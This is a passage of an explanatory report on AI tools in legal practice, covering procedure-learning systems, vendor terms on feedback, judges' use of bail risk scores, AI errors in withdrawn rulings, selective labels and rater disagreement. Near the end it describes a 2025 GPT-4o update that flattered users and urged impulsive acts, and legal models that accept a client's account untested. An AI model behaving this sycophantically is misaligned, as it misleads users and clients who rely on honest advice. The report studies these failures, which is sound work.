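A firm can also train a model on its data while keeping that data to itself. In June 2026, Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said that the company was running trials with law firms to train openly available models on how each firm handles certain complex matters, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows*. The training could also cover how a firm works with a particular long-standing client. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, from September, reports that Harvey fine-tunes models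 on historical documents that law firms provide.

Harvey has published results for this approach only on invented data. Harvey and a partner company, Engram, trained a small model on a synthetic archive of client matters totalling about 100 million tokens (word fragments). The model explored the archive, wrote structured notes and then trained on material it had generated from the archive. Compared with the untrained model, it met over 15% more of the graders' criteria on searches for relevant past work, and its completed searches used 58% fewer tokens. Because the clients were fictional, the experiment couldn't test whether the model would reveal one client's secrets to a team acting for another.

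Even if only one firm uses a model trained on client work, the model could reveal one client's information to lawyers acting for another. Law firms often act for competitors and use information barriers, which stop lawyers on one matter from opening the files of another. A search system can respect these barriers by checking each lawyer's permissions before it retrieves a document. A model's weights have no such check, so everyone who uses the model draws on everything it learned. A firm could train a separate model for each client, but it would then have less data for each.

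People in the industry also disagree about how much there is to learn from a firm's work. Artificial Lawyer doubts that many firms have methods their rivals lack, since documents circulate and competitors read them. Kardos-Nyheim agrees that precedents circulate, but argues that a firm's advantage is its lawyers' reasoning, including the arguments they considered and dropped. If that is right, a store of finished documents is a poor training set because it leaves out what the lawyers discarded. The edits between a first draft and a final one would preserve some of that material, but they are among the most confidential records a firm has.

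### Rewriting the procedures instead of the weights

Law firms have long learned from mistakes by updating their checklists. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, apply the idea to AI. Their system leaves the model's weights alone and revises the material around it: written procedures for each type of task, reference data such as deadline rules, and small programs that check dates, figures and citations. It learns in four steps:

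1. The model drafts the work for a matter without seeing the grading rubric.
2. A separate evaluator grades the finished draft.
3. A third component, the learner, receives a stripped-down account of what went wrong, without the rubric's wording or the facts of the matter, and proposes a general change.
4. The system adopts the change only if it is general enough, any new code passes safety checks and the pass rate improves. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

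If drafts keep omitting figures from the source documents, for example, the learner might add a step requiring the model to reconcile every number with those documents before finishing. The rules forbid client names, deal amounts, dates and private quotations in the procedures. A person can read and reverse each change, which addresses much of the concern about removing client information later. If a client's name slipped into a checklist, staff could see it and delete it in seconds.

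Geng and Liu tested the system on all 1,251 matters in Harvey's benchmark. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the share of criteria met rose from 79.8% to 89.9%, and the number of matters with no failures rose from 47 to 137. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of criteria met rose from 82.8% to 90.2%, but the number of matters with no failures rose only from 148 to 150. The remaining errors were mostly missing facts and wrong numbers or dates, which Geng and Liu expect better models to reduce.

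These gains warrant some caution because Geng and Liu measured them on the benchmark's own 1,251 matters, and the finished system contains exactly 1,251 written procedures. They checked that the procedures shared only general legal vocabulary with the rubrics, but a procedure can fit a task closely without repeating the rubric's wording. A test on matters that weren't used to write the procedures would be more convincing.

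The learning loop also needs a rubric for every matter, and real client work doesn't come with one. A reviewer's corrections might replace the rubric, but Geng and Liu didn't test that. A firm that tried it could at least keep the corrections and the resulting checklists on its own systems.

### Failures that hired experts may not meet

Experts can write tests only for problems they think of. Harvey's simulated matters put everything the model needs in a folder, but real clients forget to send documents, change their instructions halfway through and ask about jurisdictions that no task covers. Harvey's benchmark still has gaps, which it plans to address by adding jurisdictions, practice areas and types of work. Thomson Reuters (2026), a publisher, based its factuality comparison on 53 research questions that its own experts wrote to represent real ones. That is too few to cover much of the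 law.

Thomson Reuters fills part of the gap by having thousands of its own specialists use Thomson in their work and report its failures. They are well qualified to diagnose faults, but because they work for a publisher, they may rarely face an angry client or a same-day filing deadline.

A vendor can also learn from a live failure without training on the client's text. Suppose several lawyers complain that a tool overlooks exceptions in a schedule at the back of a contract. A hired lawyer could write ten fictional contracts with exceptions in the same place, and a rubric for each, and the developer could train on those without using the client's facts. This takes longer than training on the original edits, and it works only if staff have understood the complaint. A model trained directly on thousands of edits may learn patterns that nobody has managed to describe.

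### "Feedback" and "customer data" in vendors' contracts

A vendor's promise not to train on customer data may not cover the comments that reviewers send. Three sets of terms treat feedback differently:

| Terms | What the vendor may not train on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey, January 2026 | Requests, outputs and uploaded documents | Harvey may use it freely, but not in a way that could identify the customer, its users or its data |
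| Thomson Reuters, January 2026 | Prompts, outputs and user content, unless the customer agrees separately in writing | No mention |
| Anthropic | Customer content | Anthropic may use it at its own risk |

Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) defines feedback to include "corrections" but to exclude the customer's requests, outputs and documents. A lawyer's comment that a later decision overruled a cited case is therefore feedback, and Harvey could use it in training. Harvey can't train on the client's question or the memo. Without them it couldn't build an ordinary preference pair from a rating, so the ban also limits how Harvey can use feedback in training.

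The contract is less clear about text that fits both descriptions. If the lawyer pastes two paragraphs of the memo into the comment box and corrects them, the paragraphs are still output, but the corrections could count as feedback. A client's secret typed into a comment is also hard to classify. Harvey couldn't use it in a way that might identify the client's information, but the ban on training doesn't mention feedback. The contract caps Harvey's liability for a breach of confidentiality at $500,000 or twice the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is larger, but a leaked takeover plan could cost a client far more.

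Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) ban training only for "generative/foundational" models. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover a simple classifier that sorts documents or ranks search results. The terms also let the company use prompts and outputs to evaluate its tools, so it can observe failures in live use, which Harvey can't do with simulated matters. Automated safeguards must keep sensitive material out of the evaluation sample. Because much legal work is sensitive, the sample will probably contain too little of the work in which an error would do the most harm, which is another case of selective labels.

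These terms don't define feedback, so a customer would have to look for a definition in Thomson Reuters' general terms, which the company updated in September and October 2026, according to its *Customer Contracting Hub*. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* matter to law firms indirectly, because some legal products run on Anthropic's models. Like Harvey's terms, they have one rule for feedback and another for content.

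A firm could ask its vendor to extend the ban on training to comments and edits. It could also tell its lawyers to keep client facts out of the comment box, but that would make it harder for the vendor's staff to reproduce the faults the lawyers report.

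## Whether reviewers catch the tool's errors

A vendor can learn from lawyers' comments only about the mistakes that lawyers notice and report. The best evidence on how often reviewers notice mistakes comes from criminal courts because a risk score, unlike an AI-drafted memo, can be checked against a later outcome, such as whether a released defendant returns to court.

### What risk scores get wrong

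In their review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well the scores predict, whether they predict better than judges, and what judges do when they see the scores. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. A score can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions, because they may disregard it.

Researchers usually measure how well risk scores predict by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court or be rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Studies of six pretrial instruments, including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), report values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the scores rank roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order, which leaves reviewers many errors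 to catch.

Judges also make errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model could have cut the crime rate by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. "Crime" mostly meant failing to appear in court. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

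A judge and a score could in principle correct each other, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One analysis pooled 22 observational studies and found small falls in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment, people who received an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when those overrides help.

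Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign so far of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That conclusion applies only to risk scores because their review excludes tools that draft documents.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

The strongest evidence comes from a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides at a first hearing whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived and clerks calculated a score for every one. The judge received the score in only some cases, chosen essentially at random by case number.

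Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They counted two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again, which is observable. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that directly because the judge imposed cash bail, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

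Random assignment gets round it. Write $D=0$ for a signature bond, $Y=0$ for no misconduct, $Y(0)$ for what the defendant would do on a signature bond, and $Z$ for whether the judge saw the score (1) or not (0). The share of false positives in group $z$ is

$$\text{FP}_z = \Pr\big(Y(0)=0\big) - \Pr\big(Y=0,\, D=0 \mid Z=z\big).$$

The first term is the share of defendants who would cause no trouble if released, and nobody knows it. But chance decided who went into which group, so it is the same for both, and it disappears when researchers subtract one group from the other:

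$$\text{FP}_1 - \text{FP}_0 = \Pr\big(Y=0, D=0 \mid Z=0\big) - \Pr\big(Y=0, D=0 \mid Z=1\big).$$

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge gives 750 of them signature bonds. Without the score, 600 of the 750 stay out of trouble, and with it, 620 do. The score has then prevented 20 false negatives and 20 false positives, although nobody can identify the 20 people who escaped unnecessary bail. The method also requires that defendants not know whether the judge has seen a score, since knowing might change how they behave.

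The real results were flatter than that:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Milder than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail imposed | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It had no statistically significant effect on false negatives, false positives or the two combined, whether the outcome was missing court, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. The judge therefore changed some decisions after seeing the recommendation, and those changes seem to have been wrong about as often as right. The judge was far from relying on the recommendation blindly, but a court would hope that good advice makes a careful reviewer more accurate.

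Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for signs that the judge overrode the score in the right cases and found none. But following the score every time would have been worse, because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, particularly on non-white defendants. That result may reflect county policy much more than the score's predictions, because the county chooses which scores lead to a recommendation of bail.

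The figures come from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method ahead of the final results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the score followed it 70% of the time, but in the trial's counts, 70% is the share of decisions made without the score that matched it.

### Utah, where the judges were harsher than the score

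A second trial of the same instrument produced a different pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges used an online system and held no hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they chose to look up and, in about half of the cases, the PSA.

When Dane County judges departed from a recommendation they had seen, their decision was milder about 70% of the time. In Utah, it was harsher about 89% of the time. Utah judges with the score imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1% of all cases, compared with 52.7% for those without it. The score also made Utah judges more lenient overall. The share of defendants released without cash bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%, while in Dane County it barely changed.

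Whether those extra releases were improvements depends on what a court values. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups, according to what each would do with and without cash bail:

- "safe" defendants would not be rearrested either way;
- "preventable" ones would be rearrested only if released without bail;
- "backlash" ones would be rearrested only if the judge imposed bail;
- "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way.

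A risk score measures only the risk of crime without bail, so it cannot distinguish defendants whom bail would stop from committing a crime from those who would commit one either way. Both groups look high-risk. An override that adds bail therefore corrects an error for some high-risk defendants and achieves nothing for others, and the judge cannot tell which defendants are in which group.

Imai and colleagues then compared the two sets of decisions under many weightings of crime, bail and regret. The more a court counts cash bail as a harm in itself, the more often the decisions made with the score were better. Under other weightings, the judges did better alone or the data were inconclusive. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, partly funded this work, though the results don't clearly favor the PSA.

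### Kentucky and the return to old habits

Trials that last a few months can miss how reviewers adapt. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied what happened after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. The Intercept (2020) reports that in the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared because, Stevenson told the outlet, "Judges were going back to their prior ways."

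Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia, where judges received a score at sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the decline reassuring about automation bias, since people growing dependent on a tool would follow it more over time. It is less reassuring about supervision, because overrides would rise whether the judges had learned where the score fails or had drifted back to what they did before. In Virginia, the judges' departures from the advice varied with the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the advice implied, which is hard to explain as the correction of errors.

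Some judges never used the tool enough to supervise it. Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about an instrument that courts had to consult at sentencing, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, more because of how the courts were organised than because they distrusted technology. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges at pretrial hearings who cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. In the records, these judges appear to follow the tool, although the scores may not have influenced their decisions.

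### Why an override rate says little

Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. Three judges review the same 100:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Judge B | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Judge C | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Judges A and B both override the tool 20% of the time, but A removes more than half of the errors, while B, who overrides at random, adds 12. The defendants would have been better off with Judge C, who approves everything, than with B.

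Real judges may resemble B more than A. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. Judged only by the number of overrides, all of them would have looked like active supervisors.

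Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a later version of the study examined how the other 10% differed from the weaker judges, using details from case files that the algorithm had not been given. The better judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The sample had only 62 judges, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that some reviewers have useful information and know how to apply it.

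These comparisons score a judge only on what the algorithm was built to predict. The law may allow a judge to consider other things, such as the effect of detention on a defendant's children, and a decision made for that reason will look like a bad prediction. The 90% figure may therefore be somewhat unfair to the judges.

A low override rate is also hard to interpret. In Dane County, the judge matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it, so most of the agreement in cases where the judge did see it would have occurred anyway. A court needs that baseline to measure its tool's effect on decisions, and can get it only by withholding the recommendation in some cases or by having judges record a view before they see it.

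### Two withdrawn federal rulings

The best-documented failures with generative tools are individual cases. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Neals's ruling had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, and Wingate's had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education.

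Both judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them that October. In New Jersey, a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, which the judge's chambers prohibited. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that the rulings had gone out without their chambers' usual several stages of review.

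Lawyers for the losing side found the errors in both cases. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to the court about quotations that did not appear in the cited cases and outcomes that the ruling had stated backwards. In Mississippi, the state's lawyers asked the judge to clarify an order that named people who had no part in the lawsuit. Because they had just lost, these lawyers had good reason to read closely. A party that wins because of an invented quotation has much less reason to look for it.

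Neals responded by putting his ban on generative AI, previously oral, in writing. Wingate required a second law clerk to review every draft, and required staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The printed copies should catch an invented case or quotation, since somebody has to find the page. A written ban is clearer, but the intern had already broken the oral one, and a ban doesn't help a judge recognise AI text that reaches him anyway. Neither the ban nor the printed copies would reveal a controlling case that the draft had left out.

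These rulings are poor evidence that judges overlook errors when they check, because in both cases nobody completed the check. They do show that a review procedure protects litigants only if someone makes sure it is followed. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted rulings federal judges issued in the same months, or how many of those contain mistakes that no lawyer has noticed.

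### Measuring detection in AI drafts

There are very few published figures on how often lawyers and judges catch errors when they check AI drafts. Databases of fabricated citations include only the errors that somebody caught, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, which also requires the number that everybody missed.

A firm could measure how often reviewers catch the tool's errors by inserting 100 known mistakes into a set of memos, some in the citations and some in the reasoning. It would mix in memos without errors and ask lawyers to review them all as they would on an ordinary day. If the lawyers find 70 of the mistakes, the detection rate is 70%. The error-free memos are needed to check for false alarms, since a lawyer who objects to everything would also find all the planted errors. Reviewers who know about the test will probably read more carefully than usual, so the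 measured detection rate is likely to be higher than the rate in everyday work.

A firm can also make a rough estimate of how many errors its reviewers miss in real work by having two lawyers check the same drafts separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first lawyer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If that rate holds for all the errors, the drafts contained about $30/0.75 = 40$. The two lawyers together found 36, so about four remain. This assumes that the lawyers miss errors independently. If both trust the tool's account of a statute, neither will find the errors in it, and the estimate will be too low.

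The findings on risk scores don't easily apply to drafted memos. A risk score is a single number, and the judge reads the file separately and could decide without the score. When a tool drafts a memo, it selects the facts and frames the issues, so a lawyer who starts from the draft may never form an independent view to compare it with. Lawyers might therefore over-rely on drafts even though judges have not over-relied on scores.

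Lawyers can also ignore a tool, as judges did in Pennsylvania. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts criminal sentences, and they describe the experiment as a failure in some regards. They expect the legal profession to change more slowly than many people think. Slow change would limit the harm from missed errors for a while, but generative tools are spreading rapidly among lawyers and judges, which suggests that there is less resistance to drafting software.

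More accurate tools may not reduce the errors that reach clients. If a tool makes a serious error in 5% of memos and lawyers catch 80% of those errors, 1% of memos reach clients with a serious error. Suppose a new version errs in only 2% of memos, but lawyers relax because they now rarely see a mistake, and they catch only 40%. The share reaching clients with a serious error then rises to 1.2%. Nobody has shown that lawyers' attention falls this steeply, but a firm that measures only the tool's accuracy would not find out if it did.

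### The Home Office's immigration tool

The design of the screen can also affect what a reviewer does. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It uses rules to search immigration records for people who meet certain conditions and recommends a next action, which an official accepts or rejects.

Privacy International, a campaign group, examined training materials that the Home Office had disclosed. It reports that officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept one, and argues that this pushes them towards accepting. Lawyers for people affected by the tool told the group that officials sometimes accept a recommendation without giving reasons.

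The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information in the UK, reports the Home Office's own account in a ruling, *Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. An official who accepts a recommendation must still enter the action in a separate casework system before it takes effect. The tool is "not trained", so officials' answers do not change a model's weights. Staff check a random sample from the data and rules every year.

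The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. Privacy International points to training materials that mention deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office denies that the tool is used for decisions to impose removal directions or set bail conditions, and describes its recommendations as advice on which case to move forward. The Commissioner read the unredacted documents and accepted the Home Office's explanation. But he was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of those documents, so he did not need to test whether officials recognise a bad recommendation.

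Most of the Home Office's points are compatible with Privacy International's criticism. Suppose an official deals with 60 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to write a reason for each rejection. Rejecting ten takes half an hour, while accepting all 60 takes no extra time. Encouraging officials to reject recommendations doesn't reduce that time, and a busy official can feel pressure to accept even without a target. The extra step before an action takes effect is a more substantial safeguard, provided the official reconsiders the recommendation at that point instead of just copying it across.

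Asking officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation also leaves a one-sided record. The Home Office can read the explanations and fix a rule that officials often reject. But when an official wrongly accepts a recommendation, the file may not show what the official considered. The annual sample, as the Home Office describes it, checks the data and the rules, so it could expose a faulty rule but not a careless acceptance.

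None of this proves that the design changes what officials do. The Home Office could test this by requiring a random half of its teams to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations, then comparing how often each half accepts recommendations that a second official, working without the tool, considers wrong. If officials must always give reasons, though, they may start pasting in a standard sentence.

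### Whether design, training and time would help

Most of the reviewers in these studies saw a recommendation but had little help in finding its faults. Supporters of human review can reasonably reply that better screens, proper training and enough time might produce better supervision. The evidence for each part of that reply is uneven.

The evidence is strongest on how a tool's output is presented. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when judges kept receiving the same risk predictions but the recommendations attached to them changed. The change in recommendations alone altered the judges' decisions. The wording of a tool's output therefore matters separately from its accuracy. But moving judges towards a recommendation is different from helping them notice when it is wrong, and a persuasive screen could make errors harder to notice.

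Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessments and disagree about how useful the assessments are at sentencing. They recommend presenting risk to judges more clearly and adding more structure to the decision that follows. Courts have not yet tested whether these sensible proposals help judges catch more errors.

The most useful clue about training comes from laboratory studies of how well ordinary people predict reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants did relatively well in an experiment where they learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and considerably worse in experiments without that feedback. This comparison is weak evidence about judges, because it is between separate studies of volunteers recruited online. But judges also get limited feedback. A judge who releases a defendant may hear about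 it if something goes wrong, but never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. A court could at least tell judges what happened to the people they released, including those released against the tool's advice.

Evidence from document review suggests that a second look works if it is well directed. In Cormack and Grossman's simulations, a second assessor improved recall with few extra judgments because the software's ranking showed where to look. A drafting assistant could similarly mark the passages with the weakest support, but it would have to identify those passages itself, and it can't mark a case it never found.

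The case for giving reviewers more time rests mainly on research outside the courts, which links over-reliance on automated advice to workload and to differences in how people think. The lawyers and editors at Thomson Reuters who found gaps in a discovery tool had time set aside for that work. This is encouraging, but nobody compared them with equally expert lawyers who had ten minutes. A firm could test this cheaply by giving lawyers the same drafts with planted errors and different amounts of time. It would need to repeat the test a year or two later, because results in Kentucky looked much better in the first months than in the years that followed.

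## Whether reviewers' feedback measures legal correctness

Even honest expert feedback can mislead a developer if some kinds of mistakes are easier to notice than others. Suppose a research tool gives 1,000 answers. Fifty contain an obvious error, such as a citation to a nonexistent case, and another 50 contain a subtle one, such as a missing precedent. Reviewers flag 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and never object to a correct answer.

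| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Approved | 5 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 900 |

Half of the errors are subtle, but subtle errors make up only a tenth of the flags, and 45 of the 50 count as approved. A developer who estimated the error rate from flags would get 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

Training on this record can make the problem worse. Reviewers approved nine subtle errors for every one they flagged, so a model trained on the record learns that leaving out a precedent is usually acceptable. If the next version made no obvious errors but as many subtle ones as before, flags would fall from 50 to 5, a 90% drop, while errors would only halve.

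This is the problem of selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data predicts something other than what its developers intended. Here, the developers want to know whether an answer is legally wrong, but the model predicts whether a reviewer would object to it.

Statisticians can sometimes correct the error count by giving more weight to the kinds of case that seldom get a label. In the example, dividing the number of flags by the detection rate for each kind of error gives $45/0.9 + 5/0.1$, or all 100 errors. But a vendor rarely knows those rates, and the correction fails for any kind of error that reviewers never flag, because zero flags multiplied by any weight is zero.

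### Outcomes missing from bail records

Court data have the same gap, and *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as its example. In the data behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those missed court. Judges set bail for the other 31%, and fewer than half of them eventually got out. About 17% of all defendants therefore stayed in jail, and nobody knows how many of them would have missed court if released.

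A randomised trial can get round this gap when it compares judges' decisions with and without a score, as in Dane County. A developer who trains a model on old records has to decide what to do about each detained defendant. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested the options on 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants denied bail failed to appear, since the rest were in custody. The developer can:

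- keep the recorded outcome, which treats detained people as reliable because a jail brought them to court;
- record all of them as failures to appear, which treats the judge's suspicion as correct every time;
- leave them out;
- leave them out and give more weight to released defendants who resemble them;
- give them the outcomes of similar defendants who were free.

This choice changed the predictions more than the choice between three types of model did. Test scores were little help in choosing an option. One of the model types scored between 10.6 and 11.5 on cases with known outcomes with every option, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

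How a developer labels detained people also has legal implications. If the developer records them as failures to appear, the past suspicion that they would miss court is treated as evidence, and the next model may recommend detaining similar people. A defendant could hardly challenge such a label, because nobody can prove that they would have come to court.

A legal memo is easier to correct than a bail record. If reviewers approved a memo with a missing precedent, another lawyer can find it by researching the question again, though this takes time. But nobody can go back and release a detained defendant to see what would have happened.

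### Disagreement among lawyers

The other lawyer may also simply disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three legally trained annotators labelled the same 500 queries, and alpha was 0.615. At least two of the three chose the same label for 96% of queries, but that is a lenient measure, because with only two possible labels it would always be 100%.

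*AIReg-Bench* (2025) obtained a similar alpha, 0.651, when legal experts judged whether excerpts from technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. It calls this level too low for strong conclusions and suggests that legal judgment is partly subjective.

Reviewers can agree on most answers because they approve almost all of them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked AI analyses of human rights cases for the expected steps of reasoning. They agreed 97% of the time, but their agreement after correction for chance was only 0.14. Both figures can be right, because two lawyers who each reject a random 2% of answers will agree about 96% of the time ($0.98^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 0.96$). When almost every answer is acceptable, a vendor can't learn much from either figure about whether lawyers would agree on the bad ones.

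Agreement also depends on the task. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated AI extracts from court judgments on five-point scales, and their scores were within a point of each other at least 89% of the time on every measure. The sample had only 28 legal issues, and most of the ratings were near the top of the scale.

Preference training can turn a modest majority into a strong habit. Suppose 60% of lawyers prefer a cautious version of a clause and 40% prefer a bold one. In the DPO formula given earlier, the average loss over many such comparisons is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.6$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio margin is then

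$$m = \frac{1}{0.1}\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 4.05.$$

Training has multiplied the odds of the cautious clause by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. A model that used to offer each version half the time would now offer the cautious one 98% of the time, though developers may stop training before the model reaches that point. The reviewers in the minority may have had a good reason for their choice, such as acting for sellers when most of the others act for buyers, but a preference recorded without an explanation doesn't include that reason.

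### Ratings that reward agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when a different answer would be more accurate. Research summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this preference affects training. If the reward model learns to score agreeable answers higher on average, training makes them more common, as it did with the cautious clause.

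In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

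OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, began to withdraw it three days after the release was complete, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The update also changed the use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from ratings. The failure of the tests is more instructive because users' approval helped both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready. That made the trial poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too agreeable. A legal vendor would make the same mistake if it trained a model on thumbs-up ratings and then cited a rise in those ratings as proof of better legal work.

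OpenAI's first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Legal work is especially vulnerable to this problem because a lawyer can rate a memo as soon as it arrives, but a court may not reject its main argument until a year later.

Legal sycophancy can also be hard to recognise. *DLawBench* (2026) tests AI models in simulated consultations and compares their advice with court records as well as with the client's story. It found that models can accept a client's account without testing it and then build legal support for it. For example, if a tenant says that the landlord agreed to a lower rent by phone, a model could write an accurate memo on when oral agreements are binding without asking whether anyone can prove the call took place.

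A brief to a court should argue the client's side, but the same one-sidedness in advice on whether to sue could seriously harm the client. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the one-sidedness was appropriate. Lawyers have a professional duty to test a client's story, so they may reward agreement less than ChatGPT's users did, but a lawyer who already favours an argument may still enjoy reading a memo that supports it.

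### Ratings that people don't stand by

A rating may not reflect a settled view. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a test from psychology. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. They didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%).

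Not all of these people were fooled. In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant's written reason fitted the answer they had originally chosen. In another 21% it fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit either. Some people may have remembered their choice and barely looked at the page, so it is safer to say they failed to report the swap than that they failed to notice it.

The 91% figure is weak evidence of how a lawyer would review work on a live case. Wu's participants were not experts, had no stake in the subject and saw only one answer when they explained their choice. A lawyer on a live case has read the file and may have to sign the result. The study is closer to the work of lawyers hired to compare answers about imaginary clients, though those lawyers know far more about the subject than Wu's participants did.

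Wu's training experiments apply more readily here, because a reward model fits wrong labels no matter who supplied them. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

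Reversing the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. This is a problem for legal training data because lawyers are most likely to waver on close questions. A vendor that tracked only accuracy might not see the extent of the damage.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how consistently people rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. For these pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

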